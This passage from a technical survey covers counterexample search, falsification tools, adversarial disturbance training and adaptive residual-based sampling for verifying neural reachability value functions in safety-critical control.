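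In the same drawing, $b$ points right and 5 degrees upwards. The first step of boundary-guided backtracking takes four attempts:

| Attempt | Movement down | Movement right | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | 0.0996 | 0.0087 | outside |
| $s=1$ | 0.0364 | 0.0433 | outside |
| $s=2$ | 0.0118 | 0.0492 | outside |
| $s=3$ | 0.0025 | 0.0452 | inside |

This one step moves about 50 times as far sideways as plain backtracking did in total. When the search gets too close to the line for another such step, the attempt at $s=4$ points slightly upwards and regains some distance from the line. In ten steps, the search moves 0.42 along the boundary.

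The rotation fails when $a$ and $e$ coincide exactly, because $\hat b$ is then zero and the formula gives no direction. This happens at a point on the boundary where no small movement along the boundary would lower the objective, whether or not the point is a counterexample. The method therefore still depends on many starting points. Yang and colleagues use 1,000 per search and take ten steps from each. They leave the method's theoretical speed of convergence to further analysis.

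The experiments compare three searches on nine control tasks. One is plain backtracking, and another is projected boundary search, an earlier method that moves the state back onto the boundary after every step. Each search ran inside the same loop, which retrains the network on the counterexamples and ends when a verifier accepts the network. The figures are in thousands of loop iterations, and a dash means that the loop reached the limit of 100,000 iterations without finishing.

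| Task | State variables | Projected boundary search | Plain backtracking | Boundary-guided backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Unicycle | 3 | – | 54.1 | 6.9 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 41.0 | 33.1 | 5.9 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 21.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 43.8 | 62.6 | 2.4 |
| Point Mass | 4 | – | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | – | 51.5 | 6.3 |
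| Robot Arm | 6 | – | – | 25.2 |

With two state variables, the choice of search hardly affects the number of iterations, because the boundary is only a curve and 1,000 starting points cover it well. The choice matters more with more variables. On Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, boundary-guided backtracking needed 2,400 iterations and plain backtracking needed 62,600, and on Robot Arm only boundary-guided backtracking finished.

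Yang and colleagues' running times show that boundary-guided backtracking can also make each iteration faster. On Double Integrator, both kinds of backtracking took 1,200 iterations, but the plain kind ran for 50 seconds and the boundary-guided kind for 28.5. This is probably because turning the step gets it back inside the set after fewer attempts, each of which evaluates the network. On Cart Pole, fewer and faster iterations together cut the time from 4,590 seconds to 83.

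Projected boundary search did worst on most of the larger tasks, although it also moves along the boundary. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the repeated projection, which keeps the state near the boundary at every step even though it only has to be there at the end of the search. They add that projection may be necessary in continuous time, where a counterexample must lie exactly on the boundary.

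The comparison counts iterations of the whole loop, so it measures the search only through its effect on training. It gives one figure per task with no spread across random seeds, which makes small differences such as the one on Quadrotor hard to interpret. The largest task has six state variables, about as many as a grid can handle, and none of the tasks includes a disturbance.

### Search through simulation

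A disturbance adds variables to the search. For a one-step condition, these are just the few components of $d$ at that moment. A rollout needs a whole disturbance signal, and the search problem becomes

$$\min_{x_0,\;d(\cdot)}\; J(\pi_\theta,d)\quad\text{subject to } V_\theta(x_0,t)>0,$$

where $J$ is again the smallest margin along the trajectory. To keep the number of variables finite, a search usually restricts $d$ to a simple form. In a three-second Air3D chase, for example, a pursuer whose turn rate changes only every half second adds six variables to the three that describe the starting state. A solution with $J\le 0$ shows that the learned controller can fail from a state that the network calls safe, though not that the state is truly unsafe.

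Engineers call this kind of search falsification. A black-box falsifier needs no equations or gradients. It runs a simulation, scores how close the trajectory came to violating a requirement, and uses the scores so far to choose the next starting state and input signal. If the requirement is to stay out of the failure set, the smallest margin $J$ can serve as the score.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such tools with each other and with uniform random search, on models that include a car's automatic transmission, an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, generally with a limit of 1,500 simulations per trial.

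One transmission requirement is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tool tries to violate it by choosing the throttle and brake inputs, which in one version of the task can change at most every five seconds. Random search found no violation in ten trials. A random signal rarely keeps the throttle open and the brake released for long enough. CRLFal, which trains an input policy by reinforcement learning as it searches, succeeded in all ten trials after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, succeeded with its first simulation every time. Its prompt contains the requirement and the original signal names, so this result may just reflect general knowledge in GPT-5 that an open throttle and a released brake make a car go fast.

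For other requirements, random search is hard to outperform. It found a violation of an engine speed limit after 19 simulations on average, while ATheNA, a tool that combines an automatic score with one that an engineer designs by hand, needed 83. Guidance helps most when violations are rare and the score improves steadily as the search approaches them. Khandait and colleagues concluded that no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others.

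These benchmarks test tools on fixed systems, so they don't directly measure how well a tool would find errors in a learned value function. A refinement loop also changes the controller after every round, so it has to repeat the search each time.

### A disturbance policy trained as an opponent

Falsification produces one disturbance signal for one starting state, so each new start needs a new search. A disturbance policy is a network that maps any state to a disturbance, so once trained it can attack from every start without searching again. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains such a policy together with the controller, and a third network, the critic, estimates the value of the game between them.

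The controller is first trained without any disturbance. A disturbance policy is then trained against that fixed controller, and finally both are trained together in simulated games. During joint training, the disturbance policy is updated several times for each controller update so that it can adapt to the current controller and keep the advantage that the order of play gives the disturbance in the definition of $V$.

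A controller trained against only the latest opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep a leaderboard of earlier policies for each side. They periodically play new policies against those on the other side's leaderboard and remove the worst performers. For each training game, they draw a disturbance policy from the leaderboard, with a higher probability for policies that have won more often.

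The method was tested on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to allow comparison with a grid solution of 91 million cells. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-alarm rate of 20.4%. Against the worst disturbance from the grid solution, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states.

The learned opponent was strong, but in rollouts with it, 12% of the states where the controller fails against the true worst disturbance looked safe. A search that relied on the learned opponent would therefore miss those failures.

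The effect was smaller when Hsu and colleagues used the networks as a safety filter. They started from 395 states where the learned controller could stay safe but the ordinary one could not, and attacked with the disturbance from the grid solution. A filter that used the sign of the critic kept 94% of the trajectories safe, and one that checked a rollout against the learned opponent kept 99% safe. A third filter, which computed a region containing every state that any permitted disturbance could produce, had no failures with a horizon of 50 steps.

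The third filter still relied on the learned controller. As with any rollout, a weak controller only makes the result more conservative, but a weak disturbance can let an unsafe state pass as safe.

Later work still uses trained or simulated opponents. CRLFal trains its attacker against a fixed system, which avoids the problem of two players changing at once. Teoh and colleagues added adversarial play to DeepReach, and their evader lost more heavily to the grid pursuer, which shows the same weakness in a learned opponent.

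### Searching for the value error itself

All of these searches look for a violated condition or a failed trajectory. *SEAGuL* (Landry, Dai and Pavone, 2021) instead searches for states where the learned value differs most from the correct one. Its value function gives the lowest cost of completing a task from each state, whereas a reachability value gives a safety margin. A trajectory optimiser computes the correct value at a state by finding the best sequence of controls from there, and that value becomes a training label.

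To move towards larger errors, the search needs the gradient of the error. If $C(x)$ is the optimal cost from state $x$, half the squared error has the gradient

$$\big(V_\theta(x)-C(x)\big)\big(\nabla V_\theta(x)-\nabla C(x)\big).$$

Differentiating the network gives $\nabla V_\theta$, but $C$ has no formula because each of its values comes from solving an optimisation problem. Estimating the gradient of $C$ by finite differences would require solving at least one more such problem for each state variable.

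Duality theory offers a way to obtain the missing gradient. An optimiser that enforces a constraint can also return a multiplier, which measures how much the optimal cost would change if the constraint shifted slightly. For the constraint that fixes the starting state, these multipliers are, up to a sign, the components of $\nabla C$, so the solution that provides the label also provides the gradient. Landry and colleagues used duality to find adversarial samples with almost no additional computation.

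SEAGuL was applied to balancing an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and to landing a small glider on a perch. With the same number of samples, networks trained on the adversarial states had lower errors on new states and controlled the machines better than networks trained on random states.

The method only partly carries over to safety values. Trajectory optimisers often stop at a local optimum, so without a disturbance the margin they find is only a lower bound on the true safety value, as with a rollout. This bound can confirm false alarms but cannot confirm that a state is false-safe. With a disturbance, the margin is not guaranteed to be even a lower bound unless the optimiser also finds the worst disturbance for its chosen controls.

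### When a search finds nothing

If $N$ independent random samples all pass a test, then with 95% confidence the states that fail it fill less than about $3/N$ of the sampled volume. Even a small failing region can contain a serious error. For the speed requirement above, ten trials of 1,500 random simulations produced no violations, which implies that fewer than about one in 5,000 inputs violate the requirement, yet two of the tools found a violation in every trial.

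A gradient search from $N$ random starts supports a similar statement, but about the set of starting points from which the search would reach a counterexample. If the search also tests each starting point before moving it, this set includes all the counterexamples. An unsuccessful search is then at least as informative as $N$ random samples, though it takes more computation. It gives no reason to think that the remaining counterexamples are few or harmless, because the gradient may lead the search away from them.

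More sophisticated estimates can also be wrong. Part-X, one of the methods in the 2026 competition, divides the space of inputs into regions, fits a statistical model in each and gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that violate the requirement. One requirement is that the transmission must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the version with fixed signal formats, random search found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that about 1.3% of inputs violate the requirement. Part-X found violations in all ten of its trials, but the upper end of its interval was zero. In the aircraft benchmark, it found no violations and again gave an upper limit of zero, while four other methods reported a violation in every trial. Khandait and colleagues do not analyze these intervals in depth.

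A successful search is much easier to check, because anyone can rerun the test at the state it found. Even so, the competition's organisers could not confirm some violations reported by the tool FalCAuN, which samples signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens between them.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a verifier checked the network each time the search stopped finding counterexamples. The verifier accepted the network at the first attempt on five of the nine tasks. On the other four, it found 21 counterexamples that the search had missed, 14 of them on Robot Arm, the task with the most state variables.

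## Sampling where the equation is violated most

Once a test has found where the network is wrong, the refinement loop has to move training points towards those places. The most common rules use the residual because training already computes it. These rules come from research on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing its residual. DeepReach is one such network.

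### How the points move

Residual-based adaptive refinement (RAR), the oldest of these rules, dates from 2019. It draws a large random pool of points, computes the residual at each, adds the points with the largest residuals to the training set, trains for a while and repeats. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) gives the typical pool size as 100,000 to a million points. The training set keeps growing because points stay in it long after the network has learned to satisfy the equation there.

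Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive study of non-adaptive and residual-based adaptive sampling*, proposed replacing the whole training set at regular intervals instead. Their residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD) draws the new points from the density

$$p(x,t)\;\propto\;\frac{|r_\theta(x,t)|^k}{\mathbb{E}\,|r_\theta|^k}+c,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole domain. The fraction averages to 1, so the formula describes a mixture: a share $c/(1+c)$ of the points is uniform, and the rest have a density proportional to the $k$-th power of the residual.

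Suppose that the residual is 1 in a hot spot that fills 1% of the domain and 0.1 everywhere else. RAD then distributes 1,000 points as follows, with densities relative to a uniform draw:

| $k$ | $c$ | Density in the hot spot | Density elsewhere | Points in the hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.96 | 51 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 92 |
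| 2 | 1 | 25.6 | 0.75 | 256 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.3 | 0.50 | 503 |
| 4 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 990 |

Wu and colleagues found that $k=c=1$ is usually a good choice, and *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) still uses these values by default. Wu and colleagues also tested a hybrid, RAR-D, which adds points as RAR does but draws them from the density above.

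The simplest form of RAD also selects its points from a random pool, so it cannot concentrate them in a region where the pool has none. A small pool can easily miss a peak as narrow as the one in example B.

At every iteration, the R3 method of Daw and colleagues computes the mean residual of the current batch, keeps the points above the mean and redraws the rest uniformly, so it needs no pool. In a batch of 1,000, about ten points start inside the hot spot described above. Each update keeps these and adds about 1% of the redrawn points, so after 68 updates half of the batch lies in the hot spot, provided that training has not yet lowered the residual there. Once that residual falls to the level of its surroundings, the points in the hot spot no longer exceed the mean, and R3 redraws them too. Every batch has at least one point at or below the mean, so R3 always redraws at least one point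 uniformly.

### What the rules gain in experiments

The errors below are percentages of the size of the true solution. Burgers' equation describes a flow that develops a sharp front, and the convection equation describes a starting profile moving at constant speed. Wu and colleagues used 2,000 points in their tests on Burgers' equation and the wave equation, and Daw and colleagues used 1,000 in their tests on convection.

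| Sampling rule | Burgers | Wave | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points, fixed | 13.3 | 68.4 | 108.7 |
| Random points, redrawn during training | 1.69 | 0.72 | 56.9 |
| RAR | 0.12 | 0.81 | 43.1 |
| RAD | 0.02 | 0.09 | 64.1 |
| R3 | – | – | 2.0 |

Much of the improvement over fixed points comes from redrawing them. DeepReach already does this at every iteration, so the second row is the right baseline for reachability. Compared with that baseline, RAD reduced the error by a factor of about 80 on Burgers' equation, but only from 0.12% to 0.11% on a diffusion equation with a smooth solution. On convection it did no better than uniform redrawing. Daw and colleagues credit the RAD they tested to an earlier paper. According to Wu and colleagues, that paper's rule had $k=1$ and no constant, which may account for part of the difference.

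RAR can also make the solution less accurate. When the network had to infer an unknown coefficient along with the solution, Wu and colleagues measured a solution error of 1.12% with RAR and 0.35% with fixed random points.

These experiments deliberately use few points to bring out the differences between the rules. Daw and colleagues found that all the methods performed similarly with more than 10,000 points, and DeepReach uses 65,000 per iteration. But the equations in these experiments have only one space variable, and 65,000 points in a nine-dimensional reachability problem are far sparser than 1,000 points in these experiments.

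*RL-PINNs* (2025) estimates that RAR and RAD typically go through three to five rounds of sampling and retraining, which multiplies the training time by about the same factor.

### Resampling changes the objective

When the points move, training minimises a different average. Suppose that the loss is the squared residual and that the program draws points with density proportional to $|r_\theta|^k$, then holds them fixed while it computes the gradient. The expected gradient is

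$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r_\theta|^k\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,|r_\theta|^k}=\frac{2}{k+2}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,|r_\theta|^{k+2}}{\mathbb{E}\,|r_\theta|^k}.$$

Each step therefore goes in the direction that lowers the average of the residual's $(k+2)$-th power, which is the cube for $k=1$ and the fourth power for $k=2$. Daw and colleagues proved the corresponding relation between the losses themselves, and pointed out that the losses are not equivalent objectives because the denominator also depends on the network. Holding the points fixed during the gradient step removes that complication. Park and Tu also hold the points fixed, but use a different sampling rule. They call the method repeated gradient descent, a term from the study of learning problems in which the data depend on the current model.

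*A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* (Toscano, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generalises this correspondence to other convex functions of the residual. Weights that grow linearly with the residual correspond to minimising the squared error, while weights that grow exponentially are meant to reduce the largest error.

Importance weights restore the original objective. Dividing each squared residual by the density $p$ at its point, relative to uniform, gives

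$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{r_\theta^2}{p}\right]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta^2\big],$$

whatever the density, as long as it is positive wherever the residual is nonzero. Only the scatter of the estimate changes. In the hot-spot example, a batch of 1,000 uniform points estimates the average squared residual with a standard error of 16%. Points from RAD with $k=c=1$, correctly weighted, reduce that to 6.5%.

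The difference matters when the network cannot satisfy the equation everywhere. As a simple model, let $a$ be the residual in the hot spot and $b$ the residual in the other 99% of the domain, and suppose that any reduction in one raises the other by the same amount, so that $a+b=1$. If the program redraws the points at every step, training settles at these values:

| Sampling | $a$ (hot spot) | $b$ (elsewhere) |
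|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or any density with importance weights | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| RAD, $k=1$, $c=1$ | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| RAD, $k=1$, $c=0$ | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| RAD, $k=2$, $c=0$ | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Limit of large $k$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bound on the value error depends on the largest residual, so the last row is best for a safety guarantee. It halves the bound but makes the residual 50 times larger across 99% of the domain. Importance weights would defeat the purpose because they would restore the first row's result. If the network could bring both residuals to zero, every row would have the same minimum, and the choice of density would affect only how fast training reaches it.

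Infrequent redrawing can also prevent training from settling. If the program trains to convergence between draws, RAD with $k=1$ and $c=0$ alternates forever between $a=0.99$ and $a=0.50$. It samples the hot spot too little, then too much, which leaves no reason to sample it more than the rest at the next draw. With $c=1$, the values of $a$ are 0.99, 0.75, 0.98, 0.83 and so on, gradually settling at 0.93, because the uniform share of the points dampens the swings.

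### Training on the worst points found

In the limit of large $k$, only the largest residual counts, and training becomes a min-max problem in which a search over points raises the residual and updates to the network lower it. Wang and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in a 2022 paper, which also proved that a small average residual can coexist with an arbitrarily large error. Each iteration draws random points inside the domain and at the terminal time, then moves them 20 steps uphill on the squared residual and the squared terminal error, respectively. Each step changes every coordinate by 0.05 according to the sign of the gradient. The algorithm then updates the network with one ordinary descent step on the average loss at the moved points.

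The test problem was a control problem with random noise, a quadratic control cost and a known solution. In 100 dimensions the average error fell from 3.47% with ordinary training to 0.27% with the new method, and in 250 dimensions it fell from 6.74% to 0.95%. When the error in the gradient is included, the 100-dimensional error fell from 11.31% to 2.22%. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but the 20 uphill steps mean that each iteration of the new method takes much more computation, so the comparison does not show what ordinary training could achieve with equal computation.

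Raising the power in the loss worked much less well than the search. The fourth power gave an error of 2.42%, the eighth 53.55% and the sixteenth 113.24%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. With the sixteenth power, a point with half the largest residual contributes about 1/65,000 as much to the loss, so a few points dominate each batch. The search is also sensitive to its settings. With 20 steps of size 0.2 instead of 0.05, the error was 8.8%.

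Their theoretical case for the method is a stability theorem. It covers equations of the form

$$\partial_t u+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u-\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,|\partial_{x_i}u|^{c_i}=\varphi,\qquad u(x,T)=g(x),$$

where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, every $A_i$ is positive and every $c_i$ is above 1. The theorem measures the residual by its $L^p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the integral of its $p$-th power, and the terminal error by its $L^q$ norm. Let $\bar c$ be the largest $c_i$, which must be at most 2, and let $r_0=(n+2)q/(n+q)$. The conditions are

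$$p\ge\max\Big\{2,\Big(1-\frac1{\bar c}\Big)n\Big\},\qquad q>\frac{(\bar c-1)\,n^2}{(2-\bar c)\,n+2},\qquad \frac1{r_0}\ge\frac1p-\frac1n.$$

If these conditions hold, then as both norms go to zero, the error in $u$ and its gradient on any bounded region shrinks at least in proportion to them. The theorem measures this error in an $L^r$ norm with $r$ below $r_0$. For a quadratic control cost, $\bar c$ is 2, so in 100 dimensions $p$ must be at least 50 and $q$ above 5,000. At such high powers, the norms are close to the largest residual and the largest terminal error, so Wang and colleagues minimise these two maximums instead.

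The theorem does not cover the variational inequality of reachability. Its proof relies on the smoothing effect of a noise term, which the inequality lacks. The theorem also assumes a single player, with a penalty that grows with the strength of the control, while reachability has two players with bounded inputs. A bounded input contributes an absolute value to the Hamiltonian, which corresponds to $c_i=1$, just outside the permitted range. Finally, the theorem's equation has no counterpart to the term $l-V$.

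The case for controlling the largest residual in reachability rests on the bound from Solanki and colleagues and the convergence theorem from Hofgard. Hofgard also trained the published DeepReach network for Air3D for five more minutes on the largest residual in each batch. This reduced the maximum value error and visibly improved the faulty part of the tube. The test covers only one three-dimensional problem, and the theorem assumes that the program can find the true maximum residual, which a random batch only approximates.

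Daw and colleagues warn that training only on the worst points can make the network oscillate between peaks of the residual while losing accuracy elsewhere. When they trained on the points with the largest residuals in a dense pool, the error on the convection equation was 75.8%, worse than with uniform redrawing. Wang and colleagues' algorithm may avoid this because each of its points climbs from its own random start, so a batch can cover many peaks. Solanki and colleagues compromise by adding the largest loss in the batch to the average loss, with a weight of 10% in the main phase of training and 30% in fine-tuning.

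### What small residuals at sampled points imply

No choice of sample points can guarantee that the network is accurate between them without further assumptions. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proves this with a smooth bump function that equals 1 at a chosen unsampled point and vanishes, along with all relevant derivatives, at every sampled point. Adding any multiple of the bump to a candidate solution changes the value at the chosen point by that multiple but leaves the training loss unchanged. A given network may not be able to represent such a bump, so the result limits what can be concluded from the loss alone and does not show that any particular network has this error.

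Convergence proofs therefore restrict the functions that the network may represent. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) assumes that these functions form a compact set, which rules out ever-sharper spikes. Under this assumption, if the average residual at independent random points goes to zero as the number of points grows, the network converges in probability to the true solution. The result assumes that the points are drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas RAD and R3 change the distribution as the network changes. It also requires the set to contain exactly one solution of the equation. This requirement may not hold for reachability, because the true value function usually has kinks, and a set that excludes sharp bends may exclude it too.

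*Stable admissible neural classes and convergent physics-informed neural networks* (2026) takes a similar approach. It starts from older methods that build the solution from fixed smooth functions. Functions built this way satisfy an inequality that limits how large they can be between sample points. General neural networks do not automatically satisfy such an inequality, so the paper looks for a restricted class of networks that does.

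*Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the second derivatives of the residual to place collocation points. The average residual over a finite set of points approximates an integral, and the approximation is worst where the residual curves strongly, so the method puts more points there. Its error bound is tighter than that of a uniform grid. The training loss therefore measures the average residual more accurately, but the hot-spot example shows that this average is not the quantity a safety guarantee needs.

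### Errors that start near the terminal time

In reachability, a mistake near the terminal time $T$ spreads to all earlier times. Suppose the learned front for the moving point in example A stands still during the last 0.1 time units before $T$ and has the correct speed before that. With 2 time units left, the front lags by 0.1, and 2% of the interval is false-safe. The residual is −1 while the front stands still and zero at earlier times. As in example B, extra collocation points at the misjudged states would not help, but residual-based sampling would correctly place them near $T$.

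A repair near $T$ has to be followed by repairs at earlier times. Suppose that the new points correct the last 0.1 time units and leave the network unchanged before that. Between the two parts, the front has to return to its former position. If it does so over 0.05 time units, the residual there is −2. The residuals along the worst-case trajectory still add up to 0.1 in size, as they did before the repair, because the value error with 2 time units left has not changed. The violation is now narrower, twice as large, and further from $T$.

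On a horizon of 2 time units, RAD with $k=c=1$ now puts about half of its points in the transition and only 2.5% in the part it has just corrected. The residual in the transition does not show which side is wrong, so gradient descent can reduce it either by correcting the earlier values or by undoing the repair. Few points are left near $T$ to keep the repair in place.

Daw and colleagues saw a similar problem with the convection equation, where information travels forward from the starting time. When the training points were fixed, the loss fell steadily but the error stayed flat. The network had converged to a trivial solution whose residual was near zero over much of the domain. Very large residuals in a narrow region kept the correct solution from spreading.

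One remedy is to hold back the rest of the time interval until the network has learned the part next to the known condition. Daw and colleagues do this in a variant called Causal R3, which multiplies both the loss and the sampling criterion by a gate. Converted to reachability, with $s=T-t$ time units left on a horizon from 0 to $T$, the gate is

$$g(s)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\tanh\big(5\,(s/T-\gamma)\big)\Big).$$

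The parameter $\gamma$ starts at −0.5, where the gate excludes almost the whole interval, and the gate includes all of it by the time $\gamma$ reaches 1.5. At each iteration $\gamma$ rises by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the gated loss grows, so the gate opens slowly while residuals are large. The gate added little to R3 on the paper's benchmarks. It raised the error from 1.98% to 2.28% on convection and lowered it from 0.83% to 0.71% on the Allen-Cahn equation, a model of phase separation.

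DeepReach's curriculum also starts at $T$ and extends backward, but it follows a fixed schedule regardless of the residual. The version used by Solanki and colleagues extends the interval only when the largest residual in the current batch is below the bound they want to certify. Park and Tu applied RAD to five reachability problems without a curriculum, with mixed results.

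## Sampling near the safe-set boundary and along trajectories

Residual-based rules place training points where the residual is largest, whether or not the error there affects a safety decision. In example A, with 2 time units left, the learned value is 0.2 too high on 60% of the interval, but its sign is wrong on only 4%. At $x=4.9$ the network gives 2.1 where the true value is 1.9, and a safety filter would act the same way on either value. Only errors that change the sign affect the filter's decision, which is a reason to place training points where the learned value is near zero.

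Most solvers don't do this. According to the November 2026 tutorial by Wang and colleagues, DeepReach and its variants typically still sample uniformly.

### A band around the learned boundary

A value error can change the verdict only if it is at least as large in magnitude as the learned value. At a false-safe state, for example, $V\le 0<V_\theta$, so $V_\theta\le V_\theta-V$. If the value error is at most $b$, every misjudged state lies in the band $|V_\theta|\le b$. In example A, $b$ is 0.2, and the band contains the whole false-safe strip from 2.8 to 3 and an equally wide strip on the other side of the learned boundary. A band half as wide would contain only half of the false-safe strip.

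The simplest way to sample the band is rejection sampling, which draws points uniformly and keeps those with $|V_\theta|\le b$. In example A the band fills 8% of the interval, so one accepted point takes about 12 draws on average. Each draw needs one evaluation of the network and no derivatives. Rejection sampling needs many more draws per accepted point when the unsafe region is small and the band around it fills a tiny share of the state space.

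The alternative is to move each point to the zero level with the gradient:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{V_\theta(x,t)}{\|\nabla V_\theta(x,t)\|^2}\,\nabla V_\theta(x,t).$$

In example A, one step from $x=4.9$ lands exactly on the learned boundary at 2.8. Reaching the boundary takes several steps when the value function is curved, and adding a little noise afterwards spreads the points to both sides. But the step fails where the learned function is flat, as it is for all $|x|<1.8$ in example A. It also puts more points on some stretches of the boundary than on others.

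In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) draw 40% of each batch from a band of half-width 0.1 around the current learned boundary, 15% near obstacles, 15% near the target the machine has to reach, and 30% uniformly. Their ablations vary the network architecture, fine-tuning and loss weights, so they do not isolate the effect of the boundary points.

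A solver can also keep the same sample points and give those near the boundary more weight in the loss. *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2024) bases this weight on the true value from a grid solution. Without a grid solution, the weight has to depend on the learned value, so it has the same weaknesses as the band.

### What the band leaves out

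The width of the band depends on a bound that is often loose. In example B the largest value error is 2, so a band guaranteed to contain every misjudged state extends to $|x|=3.5$ and covers 70% of the interval. A narrower band saves computation only if the learned boundary is already close to the true one.

The band can also miss entire unsafe regions. If the network classifies all of an unsafe region as safe, the region has no learned boundary, and the band may never come near it. False-alarm regions are easier to sample because the band includes their edges. An unsafe region can be missed even with the form $V_\theta=l+(T-t)\,O_\theta$, which is exact at the terminal time. If the margin at the centre of an obstacle is −0.25, an output $O_\theta$ above 0.25 throughout the obstacle makes the learned value positive everywhere in it with one time unit left.

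Park and Tu use a form that rules this out:

$$V_\theta(x,t)=l(x)-(T-t)\,\rho\big(O_\theta(x,t)\big),\qquad \rho\ge 0.$$

Here the learned value can never exceed the margin, so every obstacle remains unsafe and keeps a learned boundary. If the dynamics do not change with time, a trajectory that the disturbance forces into the failure set passes only through unsafe states. Each connected piece of the true tube therefore contains part of the failure set and has a learned boundary inside it or along its edge. The exception is a piece whose connection to the failure set runs outside the sampled domain. The learned boundary may still lie much too close to the obstacle.

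Uniform points in each batch offer some protection against overlooked regions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) makes a similar case for exploring the space more globally and systematically, on the grounds that the resulting counterexamples better capture the shape of the failure set. But broad coverage becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied the related problem of mapping the states that a system can reach from a given set. They proved that, in the worst case, mapping this set to within a distance $r$ takes a number of independent samples that grows roughly as

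$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}}{r}\right)^{n},$$

where $L$ limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. The slopes that they measured on simulated robot arms imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight. Adversarial sampling reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The theorem does not cover adaptive samples, but in these experiments they too became less effective as the dimension grew.

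Another weakness is that the value at the boundary depends on states far from it. Under optimal play, the true value stays constant along a trajectory until its closest approach to the failure set. A trajectory that starts on the true boundary therefore stays on the boundary, which moves with time, until it touches the failure set. To cover such a trajectory, the band has to include all later times as well as the starting time.

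Even then, the trajectory can leave the band because the learned value drifts along it. In example B, the trajectory from $x=1.4$ accumulates all its error at the origin, where the learned value rises from −0.1 to 0.5. A band of half-width 0.1 contains only the first third of this rise. If the program sampled the band only at the starting time, all its points would lie around $|x|=1.5$ and none at the origin.

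### Two precedents from grid methods

Narrow-band level-set methods also compute only near the boundary. They represent a moving front as the zero level set of a function and update that function only at grid nodes within a few cells of the front. With 100 nodes per axis in three dimensions, a band ten nodes thick has about 100,000 nodes instead of a million. In nine dimensions it would still have about $10^{17}$, so the method does not make high-dimensional problems tractable.

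Narrow-band grid solvers start from the known front at the terminal time. They keep each time step short enough that the front moves less than one cell, and they rebuild the band before the front reaches the edge. The true front therefore stays inside the band, apart from grid error. A neural solver places its band around the network's current estimate of the boundary, which may be wrong at any time in the horizon, so the band can miss the true front.

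Variable-resolution grids address the dependence on distant states. Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, start with a coarse grid and combine two measures to choose which cells to split. Influence is how much a change at one state affects the value at other states, and variance is how much the reward collected from a state can differ from its expected value. A cell far from a decision boundary can therefore still be worth refining. They tested this method on a two-dimensional problem of driving a car up a hill, and on four-dimensional problems with a space shuttle and with two aircraft that have to meet. Munos and Moore (2002), in *Variable Resolution Discretization in Optimal Control*, compared a range of splitting rules, including local ones that use only information from the cell itself.

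In example B, the equation fails only in a tiny region at the origin, but with 2 time units left, the worst-case trajectories from 40% of the interval end in that region. A rule based on influence would therefore refine the origin, even though it is 1.5 away from the learned boundary.

In a Markov chain, the influence of state $i$ on state $j$ is the expected number of visits to $i$ starting from $j$, with later visits discounted. Simulated trajectories can estimate these counts without a grid, which suggests training on the states that simulated trajectories visit when the state space is high-dimensional.

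### Tracing the true boundary backward

For some systems, one can trace boundary trajectories without a learned value function. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a trajectory on the boundary of the safe set touches the failure set without entering it. At the moment of contact, the trajectory's velocity must be tangent to the edge of the failure set, because otherwise the trajectory would cross that edge.

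A drone that moves only vertically makes a simple example. Full thrust gives it an upward acceleration of 2.2 m/s² after gravity, and it must not hit the floor. A trajectory that barely avoids a crash reaches the floor at zero speed. Running it backward under full thrust gives the height

$$z=\frac{v^2}{2\times 2.2}$$

at vertical speed $v$. A drone falling at 2 m/s therefore needs 0.91 m to stop, and this point lies on the true boundary, whatever any network says.

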